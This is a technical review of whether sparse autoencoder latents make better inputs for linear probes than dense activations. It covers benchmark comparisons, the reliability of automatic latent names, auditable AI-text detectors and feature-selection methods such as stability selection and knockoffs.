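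With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and switching to it on those tasks slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The other 99 tasks kept the same probe, so the whole loss comes from these 14.

The rule slightly disadvantages SAE probes. The team added six of them, from three dictionary sizes and two list lengths, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one gets the top validation score by luck. But the best baseline also beat the best SAE probe in a direct comparison. The SAE probes had a slight advantage too, because the team had looked at test scores when choosing which SAEs and list lengths to use.

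A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B found no overall benefit either, though SAE probes did stand out on a few tasks. The team also compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs were only slightly better and the difference was not statistically significant, so outdated SAEs were not the problem.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in harder conditions and found no meaningful average improvement in any of them. They cut the training set to as few as two texts, varied the share of positive texts from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They ran these tests because there was good reason to expect SAE probes to do better in such conditions, since by Ng's theorem an L1 probe can learn from few examples if a few latents are enough to detect the concept.

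The rule picked SAE probes more often here, on up to 40 tasks, partly because several methods reach a perfect validation score when there are very few texts, and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The rule does not work for flipped labels, because the validation labels are wrong too, so the team instead compared the dense logistic probe with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary.

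Perhaps Ng's saving did not appear because few of the concepts depended on only a handful of latents. On most tasks, accuracy rose fairly smoothly as the number of latents grew from 1 to 512. If a few latents had been enough to detect the concept, accuracy should have risen quickly and then levelled off.

### A latent that missed the French

In eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts. Three tasks changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of existing tests of grammar and logical entailment. SAE probes often generalised worse to the changed texts than the dense logistic probe did.

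One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, and its automatically generated description also mentioned living rooms. On French translations of the texts, its AUROC dropped to 0.64. The team then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and inactive on the French one.

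Irrelevant latents could also have made the probe worse on French texts. To test this, the team had a language model rank a probe's eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. For "living room", going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on French texts by only 0.024, while the best latent had lost about 0.35 between English and French. Most of the problem was therefore in the latent itself, which detected an English phrase. An auditor could not have discovered this from the latent's accuracy on English texts or from its description. A dense probe can use any direction that English and French texts share, but training on English alone does not guarantee that it will find one.

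### Reading the whole text

Reading only the last token puts latents at a disadvantage, because each latent is active on few tokens. A latent for "living room" may be active on that phrase but not at the end of the sentence. Max-pooling can reduce this problem by taking each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this with 128 latents on a random sample of 60 tasks. SAE probes that read the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of tasks, and the share rose to 19.6% with max-pooling.

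This comparison lets the SAE probe read the whole text while the baseline reads one token. The team therefore built a dense probe that also reads every token. If xₜ is the activation at token t, its score for a text is

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + …

Each aₜ is proportional to exp(xₜ · q), and the a's add up to 1. Training sets the vector q, which determines which tokens count most, and the vector v, which determines what the probe detects in them. When this probe was included in the baselines, and validation texts were used to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some of the 60 tasks may not have counted, and the win rates differ by only a handful of tasks.

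A weak baseline may also explain an earlier result in favour of SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes did slightly better on one dataset about biological weapons, after max-pooling both the latents and the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raw activations worked poorly in their own tests. They argue that it does not suit raw activations because individual coordinates are unlikely to be meaningful. Over a long text, a coordinate's highest value can come from any of the unrelated concepts that affect it.

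Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about latents. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant's team pooled latents over tokens, set each value to 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and trained probes on the whole dictionary instead of a few preselected latents. These probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, but the baselines used only a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues binarised their own pooled latents in the same way, their results got worse, though this was not a full replication because it built on their experiment with 128 preselected latents.

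Lamsiyah and colleagues are cautious about why the two studies disagree. Both studies tried pooling, so pooling alone cannot be the reason. The win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7% within one study, so the choice of baseline does matter. But showing that baselines explain the whole disagreement would require repeating the comparison with the same model, data, selection method and classifier. For a concept known in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe and giving every method the same number of labels.

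### The missing combination

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) came close to comparing an L1 probe on raw activations with one on latents. They used the same method on latents and on coordinates of the residual stream, fitting an L1 probe, keeping the k inputs with the largest weights, and training a new probe on those alone.

The experiment used sentences generated from a grammar, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence had labels for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. A probe's score was the correlation between its output and the true label.

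In Gemma-2-2B, probes needed more raw coordinates than latents for most types of SAE. With these SAEs, about ten latents recovered most of the performance of a dense probe on the full activation. Latents from the simplest type, which uses an L1 penalty, did no better than the same number of raw coordinates. Raw coordinates did far better in the much smaller Pythia-70M than in Gemma-2-2B. The team suggests that this may be because ten coordinates are a larger share of a small model's activation (10 of 512, compared with 10 of 2,304).

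If the list can have only about ten entries, latents may be the better input, even though a dense probe on raw activations is at least as accurate as a sparse probe on either input. This would make sense if concepts lie along directions that are spread over many activation coordinates but match a few latents.

The experiment favoured latents in some ways. Four concepts in template sentences are far simpler than most of the 113 tasks, and the team trained most of the SAEs on the same kind of sentence. One of the two best types also read a different layer. However, an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text also began to level off at around ten latents.

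Limiting L1 probes to a short selection of features lowered accuracy by a few percentage points in the studies of machine-written text and hallucination, so an L1 probe on raw activations would probably trail the dense baseline on the 113 tasks too. It is harder to predict whether it would beat the SAE probes. Neurons in the strict sense might make better inputs for it than the residual stream, but neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues tested them.

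### Concepts that occur together

Mueller and colleagues also varied how often two concepts occurred together in the training sentences. For example, they made sentences about science increasingly likely to be positive while keeping the two independent in the test sentences. Dense probes identified the concepts much better than the best single latent until the correlation in training reached about 0.9. The probes' performance was steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined.

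One type of dictionary, the sparse shift autoencoder, still performed well even when the correlation was complete. It learns from the differences between the activations of two texts instead of from single activations. A dictionary may therefore be the better choice when the labelled texts almost never separate the concept from something else, although this evidence comes from template sentences.

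The team also compared two ways of choosing neurons (their word for any coordinate) for a short list. Choosing by L1 weight worked better for the shortest lists, but choosing by difference in means generally overtook it somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10. This may be because the difference in means scores each coordinate separately, so its first few choices can be near-duplicates that add little to one another. A longer list has room for duplicates, and combining them averages out noise.

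Gurnee and colleagues had found the opposite order in the Pythia models, so neither method is reliably better for lists of this length. Trying both takes little effort.

### When the true features are known

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has failed or the researchers' labels don't match the model's concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations whose true features are known. It gives each of 16,384 features its own nearly random direction in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and others can never be active together. The activations are sparse sums of these directions, as SAEs assume.

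They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction. They counted an active latent as a prediction that its feature was present. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic probes trained on the raw activations with labels averaged 0.974.

The two numbers are not directly comparable. The probes had labels for every feature and a cut-off tuned to maximise F1, while the latents had neither. The probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, whereas a latent could match a rarer one. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. An L1 probe that combined several latents might close part of the gap.

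The probes had an average AUROC of 0.9999, so almost all the information was linearly readable despite heavy superposition. The latents' low scores are therefore not due to the features being hard to detect in the activations.

These probes used an L2-type penalty, so they belong in the same cell of the table as Kantamneni and colleagues' dense baseline. An L1 probe on the raw coordinates would probably do badly on this benchmark, because the benchmark's features lie along nearly random directions instead of the coordinate axes.

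### One latent per concept

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the shortest possible list, a single latent, on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of the latents, and a language model wrote texts about them. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. Some negative test texts used a related word in a different sense, to make the task harder.

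| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, as a dense direction | 0.942 |
| Dense linear probe | 0.940 |
| Single latent, chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 |
| Single latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The two rows for single latents differ by 0.22, although both use the same dictionaries. Latents chosen by description must therefore do poorly mainly because the wrong latent is chosen, not because the dictionary lacks a suitable one. Wu and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the automatically generated descriptions, which often focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

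A single latent chosen using labels came within 0.025 of the best dense method. But counting words did almost as well, which suggests that many of these concepts can be detected from the words in the text. The latents may have been at a disadvantage in the smaller model, because the team applied SAEs trained on the original version to the instruction-tuned one. Latents had no advantage on rare concepts either. When the team added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that about 1% of texts were positive, the ranking of the methods changed little.

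Wu and colleagues also found that latents worked poorly for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later got much better steering results after using labelled data to select and describe latents. An L1 probe on latents also uses labels to choose its inputs, so a bad description cannot affect which latents it selects. A bad description can still mislead someone who reads the list of selected latents.

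## Which approach gives an explanation that a person can check?

So far, an L1 probe on SAE latents whose names have been tested gives the explanation that is easiest to check. A person can read what each latent responds to, look at the passage where it was active and see how far it moved the verdict. But another language model writes the names, and some are too broad or wrong. A single verdict can also depend on about a hundred latents, more than most people would check. An ordinary dense probe can work as well for finding one serious fault in a dataset.

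The L1 penalty shortens the list of latents but doesn't give any of them a meaning, so the latents also need names. An auditor who reads that latent 4800 has a weight of 0.7 can repeat the arithmetic, but can't judge whether the latent is a good reason for the verdict without knowing what it represents.

### How automatic naming works

A dictionary can have a million latents, too many for people to name. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons from texts that activated them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did the same for SAE latents. They ran a model over 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent was active. They then showed a larger model 40 short excerpts per latent, with the active words marked, and asked for a brief description. At their prices, naming a million latents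 would cost about $200.

A name's score measures how well a second model, given only that name, predicts where the latent is active. In simulation, the model predicts the strength of the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it predicts which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its name is "the word bank". The name could score well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right word, and worse on detection, because it also fits passages about money.

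Paulo and colleagues found that using only the excerpts with the strongest activations tends to give names that are too narrow, while sampling excerpts evenly from weak to strong activations can give names that are too broad.

A good name also doesn't show that the model uses the latent. These names describe the texts that activate a latent, which may not match its effect on the output. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it.

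### How reliable are the scores?

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline for guessing. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses 14 excerpts per latent, ten random and four from texts that activate it. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be correct on about ten of the 14, or 71%.

Scores also depend on which examples the researchers draw. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring for about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one choice at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores due to stable differences between latents, so 1 is perfect. For detection, the most stable score, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93 when they reworded the names, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new examples from the same collection of text. For fuzzing, it never exceeded 0.35. With new examples,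 the ten latents with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets would.

Reliability is also low when all the latents have about equally good names, so a low value doesn't prove that the names are bad. But low reliability is a problem for any fixed threshold, because a latent near the threshold may pass with one set of examples and fail with another. This changes the inputs available to an L1 probe before it selects anything. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes testing the examples directly instead, for instance by asking a judge to find the excerpt that doesn't belong with the others.

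### A detector built from named latents

People already use AI-text detectors on student essays and peer reviews, and anyone wrongly accused needs to be able to contest the verdict. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this purpose in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and recorded each latent's highest value in a document. A Gemini model named each latent from ten documents, then used the name to predict how strongly the latent was active in 50 documents. They scored each latent by the rank correlation between its predicted and actual strength, discarded those that scored below 0.7, and trained an L1 logistic regression on the rest.

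They compared three versions of this detector with a fine-tuned neural detector and with an L1 probe on about 930 features of grammar and punctuation. The table gives AUROCs. The first column covers held-out texts from the same pool as the training data, and the other two cover different collections.

| Detector | COLING, same pool | COLING, test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
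| Named latents from the fine-tuned detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Named latents from the original model, SAEs tuned on the task's texts | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Named latents from the original model, standard SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Grammar and punctuation features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

The version with tuned SAEs was less accurate than the neural detector on familiar texts but much better on the COLING test set. When both were set to wrongly flag 5% of the human texts in that set, it caught 89% of the AI texts and the neural detector caught 53%. The filter on names barely lowered this version's AUROC, which was 0.959 without the filter.

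The better results on unfamiliar text probably come from using the original model, not from using latents. Latents from the fine-tuned detector did slightly worse than the detector itself on the COLING test set. Dugan and colleagues did not train an ordinary dense probe on the original model's activations, and such a probe might do just as well. Their results therefore don't conflict with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that dense probes usually beat SAE probes.

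The explanations are still long. On general text, an average of about 100 named latents contributed to each verdict in both versions that use the original model, and about 42 in the version that uses the fine-tuned model.

### Do the names explain the verdicts?

Setting a latent to zero in the probe gives its importance score, but this calculation doesn't test whether the latent's name is accurate. Dugan and colleagues therefore had a Gemini model rewrite documents to remove only what a latent's name describes, then ran the rewritten documents through the detector. If the name is accurate, rewriting should change the detector's output about as much as setting the latent to zero.

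On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two effects across latents was 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the version of the detector and whether it used the filter. On general text it was 0.36 to 0.62. Many of the common latents in general text respond to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which an editor can rarely remove without changing the meaning. The filter raised the correlation in every version. Even among latents that passed the filter, the correlation was higher for those with better-scoring names (0.87 in the top quarter, 0.78 in the bottom quarter), so the scores are somewhat informative.

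However, a rank correlation does not measure the size of the effects. One latent for peer reviews was named for forms of the verb "to be". Setting it to zero changed the log-odds by 0.03, while rewriting the text changed them by 0.54. Rewriting also changes more than its target. In one unfiltered version on general text, it moved the targeted latent by 25% of its typical activation and the other active latents by an average of 22%.

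In a second experiment, the editor received the ten latents that pushed a document most strongly towards "AI" and the ten that pushed it most strongly towards "human", with the passages responsible. On general text, one round of editing with this list flipped 27% to 34% of the detected AI texts to "human", compared with 11% to 21% for general advice on avoiding an AI style. The list also came with numerical targets that the general advice lacked, so the difference can't be attributed to the latents' names alone. On peer reviews written by Llama, editing with the list flipped only 3.4% of verdicts by the detector with tuned SAEs, while the general advice flipped 13.2%. Dugan and colleagues explain that this detector spreads its evidence over about 150 frequently active latents, which a short list can't capture. An auditor who reads only the top ten latents would therefore also miss most of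 the evidence.

### What the audit found

All the trained detectors were almost perfect on peer reviews from the generator they were trained on, so Dugan and colleagues suspected a shortcut. They read the most influential latents and found one named "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", which was active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 written by GPT-4o. A latent for an opening square bracket was active in seven human reviews and 22,541 by Llama. A latent for a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop was active mostly in human reviews (45,779, compared with 30 by AI).

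These patterns have nothing to do with the content of a review, and a person who happens to format text the same way could be falsely accused. Dugan and colleagues argue, however, that a formatting habit is a legitimate clue if AI models show it in many settings. A list of named latents at least lets the people who run a detector decide which ones it may use.

Wrong names are harder to deal with. In one published example, a detector gave an AI-written interpretation of a newborn's blood test an 89% probability of being AI text. The log-odds were 2.14, and a single latent contributed 2.10. Without it, the probability would have been about 51%. The latent's name, which had a score of 0.86, includes the phrase "filler text commonly used by ai language models when declining personal questions", but the latent was active on words such as "Please note that". Someone who read only the name would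 look for a refusal in a medical interpretation, so an auditor also needs to see the highlighted words.

Dugan and colleagues also warn that names tend to be too broad. Suppose a latent is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data. The naming model will probably call it "the word Tom". The score cannot reveal the mistake, because the test texts come from the same data. Such mistakes are also easy to miss because the test marks a random word in documents where the latent is inactive, and that word will rarely be "Tom". In an informal check, the team had language models turn names into search patterns. About half the names matched their latents almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

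Several entries can also have nearly the same meaning. Of the 18 latents that most strongly favoured "human" in one detector for general text, four have names that refer to newline characters and three have names that refer to contractions such as "don't". Anyone who reads the entries one at a time will underestimate how much this detector relies on line breaks.

### Do names require a dictionary?

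People can name coordinates as well as latents, so the advantage of a dictionary needs a direct test. Shen (2026) ran one in *SAE-Audit*, using probes to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. All the inputs came from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes used only whether each input was present in the plan, not how strong it was.

A language model named each selected input, and a second model used the name to try to pick out the ten active passages in a set of 20. The active passages were those with the strongest activations in the standard test, but ranged from weak to strong in the harder test. A name passed if the second model's answers had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the correct answers.

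| Input | Number selected | Passed standard test | Passed harder test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 162 | 46% | 25% | 64.8% |
| "Neurons" | 92 | 25% | 7% | 56.9% |
| Random directions | 162 | 20% | 4% | 62.9% |

Probes on random directions came within two percentage points of the accuracy of probes on SAE latents, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. But hardly any of the random directions had a name that passed the harder test, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a person could understand its inputs. The harder test is more relevant here because the probe can count a latent as present even when it is only weakly active. Three quarters of the SAE latents have no name that passes this test.

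The comparison gives the SAE an important advantage because its probe could select only from latents whose names had passed an earlier test, whereas Shen did not filter the other two kinds of input. Even so, fewer than half of these latents passed the standard test with new names and new passages, which suggests that some passed the first test by luck.

The "neurons" here are the layer's 4,096 coordinates with negative values set to zero, so the result is not evidence about the neurons inside a feed-forward layer. It is also only weak evidence about the coordinates used in full, because the probe used just the two largest on each token. A few unusually large coordinates could fill both places on most tokens, which may be why only 96 coordinates appeared in between 1% and 50% of the plans.

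A test that doesn't rely on names gives better evidence for the SAE dictionary. Experts had annotated 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single input on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. SAE latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and five for the "neurons". The random dictionary was the same size as the SAE's, and neither was filtered beforehand.

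### The part that a short explanation leaves out

Shen's probe can explain a prediction exactly, as a product of factors that raise or lower the odds. In the published example, a study of rectal cancer, the probe listed the five concepts with the largest weights and combined the other 30 into one factor. The odds that the trial would stop early were

1.25 × 1.25 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.78 × 1.92 = 1.06

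which is a probability of about 52%. The last factor, 1.92, belongs to the 30 concepts that the explanation doesn't name. Without it, the odds would be 0.55 and the probability about 36%, so the unnamed concepts reversed the verdict. One of the five named concepts also looks wrong. Its name is "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", but the passage on which it was most active reads "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

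Deleting the quoted passages changed the probe's predictions on this task 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages did. For two language models that explained their own predictions, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.2. The probe had no such advantage on another task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol.

Keeping explanations this simple can reduce accuracy. A dense probe on the same layer predicted whether trials would finish with a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 64.8% for the probe on named concepts. The two were equal, at about 74%, at predicting whether trials would last longer than the median of about a year and a half. A probe on the latents' full activations roughly matched the dense probe on both tasks, but its five largest contributions accounted for only 2% to 3% of a prediction, so a short explanation would leave nearly all of the prediction unexplained.

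### Finding the same faults with a dense probe

A dense probe also revealed two faults that Kantamneni and colleagues had found through SAE latents. One was in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. The team later found the same kind of error by looking at where an ordinary logistic probe disagreed with the labels. In a check of 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

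The second fault was in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token, which was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. To see whether a dense probe could also reveal this, the team ran one over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

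With this method, a person reads the tokens on which the probe scores highest, so it needs no dictionary or automatic naming. In both cases, though, the team already knew about the fault from the latents, which makes it easier to recognise. A dense probe also gives only one score per token, so a dominant shortcut could hide weaker ones. Kantamneni and colleagues note that latents can separate several independent features, and that public websites provide names for many of them.

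The descriptions of latents can also be misleading. One latent detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone relying on descriptions would have missed it.

On sentences with wrong labels, the single latent for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was more accurate than the dense probe. One likely reason is that a probe with more parameters can learn some of the errors in its training labels. But all three were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single latent must have been less accurate than the two probes on sentences with correct labels.

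### Would the same names come back?

Neither Dugan and colleagues nor Shen reports whether a refitted probe would select the same named latents. Shen refitted the probe for trial completion on 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 trials, but reports only how many concepts it kept: 279, 283, 236 and 162, respectively. The list must have changed, because even if all 162 concepts from the largest sample were among the 279 from the smallest, 117 would have disappeared, and the Jaccard similarity between the two lists would be 0.58.

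Shen set C to 300 divided by the number of trials, which keeps λ at 1/300 throughout, so the strength of the penalty doesn't explain the change. Smaller samples are noisier, so more concepts probably passed this fixed threshold by chance. Each sample also contained all the smaller ones, so even a direct comparison of the lists would have overstated how well they agree on new trials.

Some of the turnover may be harmless. About 15% of the names in Shen's vocabulary are near-duplicates, and replacing "pilot study label" with "trials labelled feasibility or pilot" would hardly change the explanation. A fair check would therefore compare which latents are selected, what they mean and where they are active.

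## Which procedures make a selection more trustworthy?

Each procedure fixes one weakness of an L1 selection and leaves others, so a careful audit has to combine several. Grouping correlated units stops near-duplicates from replacing one another at random. Refitting on many half-samples removes most coordinates that the probe selected by luck, but the probe can select a proxy in every refit. Knockoffs target proxies directly but need an accurate model of how activations are distributed.

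### Keeping near-duplicates together

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. Training minimises

loss + λ₁ ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … ) + (λ₂/2) ( w₁² + w₂² + … )

The list stays sparse, but similar features tend to share weight, which Zou and Hastie called the grouping effect. If two selected features have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the optimality conditions imply that their weights differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, which goes to zero as the features become identical. This bound assumes that the loss is half the mean squared error and that the target and features are standardised.

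In the earlier example with near-duplicates P and Q, the Lasso gave Q no weight at λ = 0.3. With λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.1, the elastic net gives P a weight of 0.12 and Q a weight of 0.07. Q now enters the model at λ₁ = 0.45 instead of 0.21, so a small change in the data is much less likely to remove it from the list.

The elastic net produces a longer list, since ten coordinates with the same information can take up ten entries. In an extreme case, Chaudhry and colleagues used the penalty inside sparse autoencoders, and more than 200 latents stayed active per activation, compared with about 22 in one of their L1 versions. The penalties may not have been equally strong, however.

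Clustering keeps the list short by reporting each group of correlated units as one entry. Researchers can form the groups from unlabelled texts, then count a group as selected whenever the probe selects any of its members. If the probe selects different members in different fits, each unit may look unreliable, but the group's selection frequency can still be 100%. *Stability Selection*, discussed below, suggests counting whole sets this way, and *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) develops a method for clusters.

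It is safer to group coordinates only when every pair in the group is highly correlated, because if A correlates at 0.7 with B, and B at 0.7 with C, A and C can still be uncorrelated. Larger groups are also more likely to be selected by chance. A probe that picked 70 of 9,216 coordinates at random would include at least one from a given group of 100 about 53% of the time. A group's selection frequency therefore needs to be compared with that of random groups of the same size.

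*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) reports groups in this way for DNA sequences. The density of one pair of bases, C followed by G, repeatedly appeared in its models as a predictor of where a particular chemical mark first returns. Different models expressed this density as a raw count, a ratio or a number of distinct patterns, and the team merged these into one entry. That entry alone had an AUROC of 0.84, while models with ten features reached at most 0.87. A biologist learns more from the merged entry than from three competing ones, though it no longer identifies a single feature.

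### Repeating the selection on half-samples

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a way to remove features that a method selects by luck. For an L1 probe, it works like this:

1. Draw a random half of the texts.
2. Lower λ from its maximum until q coordinates have entered the probe, and record them.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the coordinates that appear in at least a share π of the repetitions.

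Under assumptions described below, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ( (2π − 1) p )

where p is the number of candidates. With the 9,216 coordinates of BERT, q = 70 and π = 0.8, this is 4,900/(0.6 × 9,216), or about 0.89. On average, less than one coordinate on the final list would be false.

The derivation is easiest to follow in a variant from *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011), which fits a probe to each half of every random split. If an irrelevant coordinate is selected no more often than the average coordinate, each probe selects it with probability at most q/p, which is 0.76% here. The halves share no texts, so both probes select it with probability at most (q/p)². Summed over p coordinates, this gives at most q²/p, or 0.53, irrelevant coordinates selected in both halves of a split on average. A coordinate selected in at least 80%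 of the halves must be selected in both halves of at least 60% of the splits, so the expected number of irrelevant coordinates that reach this threshold is at most 0.53/0.6, or 0.89.

Here "false" means that the coordinate's true weight is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the texts are independent, that the method does no worse than random guessing, and that the irrelevant coordinates are exchangeable, meaning that the method treats them all alike and none is more likely to be selected than another. Proxies violate this last assumption. Shah and Samworth need neither of the last two assumptions, but their guarantee is weaker. It limits only the number of selected coordinates that a single half-sample would rarely select, which with the numbers above means at most 0.76% of the time. It therefore doesn't cover a proxy that half-samples select 60% of the time.

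The formula is also easy to misuse, because adding 9,216 dead latents to the candidates would halve the bound without improving the selection. The bound doesn't apply to the BERT study's 80% rule, because the study's 15 fits did not use half-samples.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 4,088 genes measured in 115 bacterial samples, where the target was the rate of vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so that only those six could be relevant. The Lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes, while stability selection ranked four of the six real genes above every shuffled one. This is good evidence that stability selection removes features selected by chance. However, shuffling also broke the correlations between the six genes and the rest, so the test contained no proxies.

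The bound can be very conservative. Shah and Samworth applied both the original bound and a sharper one to L1 logistic regression on 1,908 genes from colon tissue. With q = 8 and the same limit of 0.5 on the expected number of rarely selected genes, they kept an average of 1.1 genes using the original bound and 5.1 using the sharper one. The longer lists also gave better predictions.

### Stable but wrong

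Resampling does not reliably remove a proxy, because it changes which texts the probe learns from but not how the coordinates correlate. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, simulated this with 1,000 variables, of which five were relevant and either one or five were proxies that violated the irrepresentable condition. Each result comes from 200 training sets.

| Procedure | Selected a proxy (200 or 400 observations) | Found the exact set (400 observations, one proxy) | Found the exact set (400 observations, five proxies) |
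|---|---|---|---|
| Stability selection with the Lasso | 69.5–98.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| The same with noise added to the variables | 0–5.0% | 68.0% | 8.5% |
| Stability selection with a fixed elastic net | 0.5–2.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| Stability selection with several elastic nets | 0.5–3.5% | 78.5% | 48.0% |

With 100 observations, ordinary stability selection picked a proxy in about 16% of training sets, and more data made the problem worse. All the procedures set their cut-off at the largest gap between selection frequencies. A fixed cut-off of 80% would not reliably have kept the proxy out, because with 400 observations and one proxy, the probability of selecting it in a half-sample was 0.79.

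Adding independent noise to the variables helps because, on average, it has the same effect as a squared penalty. The noise increases each variable's variance but leaves the covariances unchanged. Replacing the noise with an elastic net worked at least as well, so the randomness itself did not help in this design.

A squared penalty changes the total in the irrepresentable condition, which must stay below 1 in size. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated, Nouraie and colleagues show that the new total is

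( A + λ₂B/λ₁ ) / ( 1 + λ₂ )

In the simulated design, the total for the Lasso (A) is 1.125, and the irrelevant variable's covariance with the target (B) is −0.1. At λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.25, the total falls to 0.5 and the proxy drops out. The squared penalty shrinks large weights more than small ones, which adds errors. In this design, those errors happen to offset the proxy's correlation with the errors left by L1 shrinkage.

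The earlier three-feature example, in which x₃ is a proxy for x₁ and x₂, behaves differently because A and B are both 1.2. At λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.25 the total rises to 3.36, so an elastic net would select x₃ even more readily than the Lasso does. Unlike the simulated proxy, which was almost uncorrelated with its target, x₃ predicts the target better than either relevant feature does. Proxies like x₃ are probably the greater worry for probes, since L1 selection favours coordinates that predict the concept well. Adding noise can also make selection less accurate when the relevant variables correlate with each other. In one such design, single Lasso fits found the right set 34–45% of the time, and the best rate with added noise fell to almost zero as the sample grew.

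Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised Lasso can remove x₃ by multiplying each feature's penalty by a random factor in each fit, for instance 1 or 2 with equal probability. With unlimited data and a small λ, the probe then always selects x₁ and x₂. It leaves out x₃ only when the penalty on x₃ doubles and at least one of the other two doesn't. This happens in three of the eight combinations, so x₃ has a selection frequency of 62.5%, and a cut-off of 80% removes it. In the vitamin experiment, the randomised version ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one.

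Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, in linear regression, this method can select the right features even where the irrepresentable condition fails, provided the relevant effects are large enough. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie and colleagues object that its random weights may add variability. They instead penalise each feature according to a ranking that accounts for correlations, which helps only if the ranking puts relevant features above their proxies.

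### Competing against synthetic copies

Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, test whether a feature adds anything once the others are known. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no connection with the labels beyond what the real features explain. The probe trains on the originals and the copies together, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

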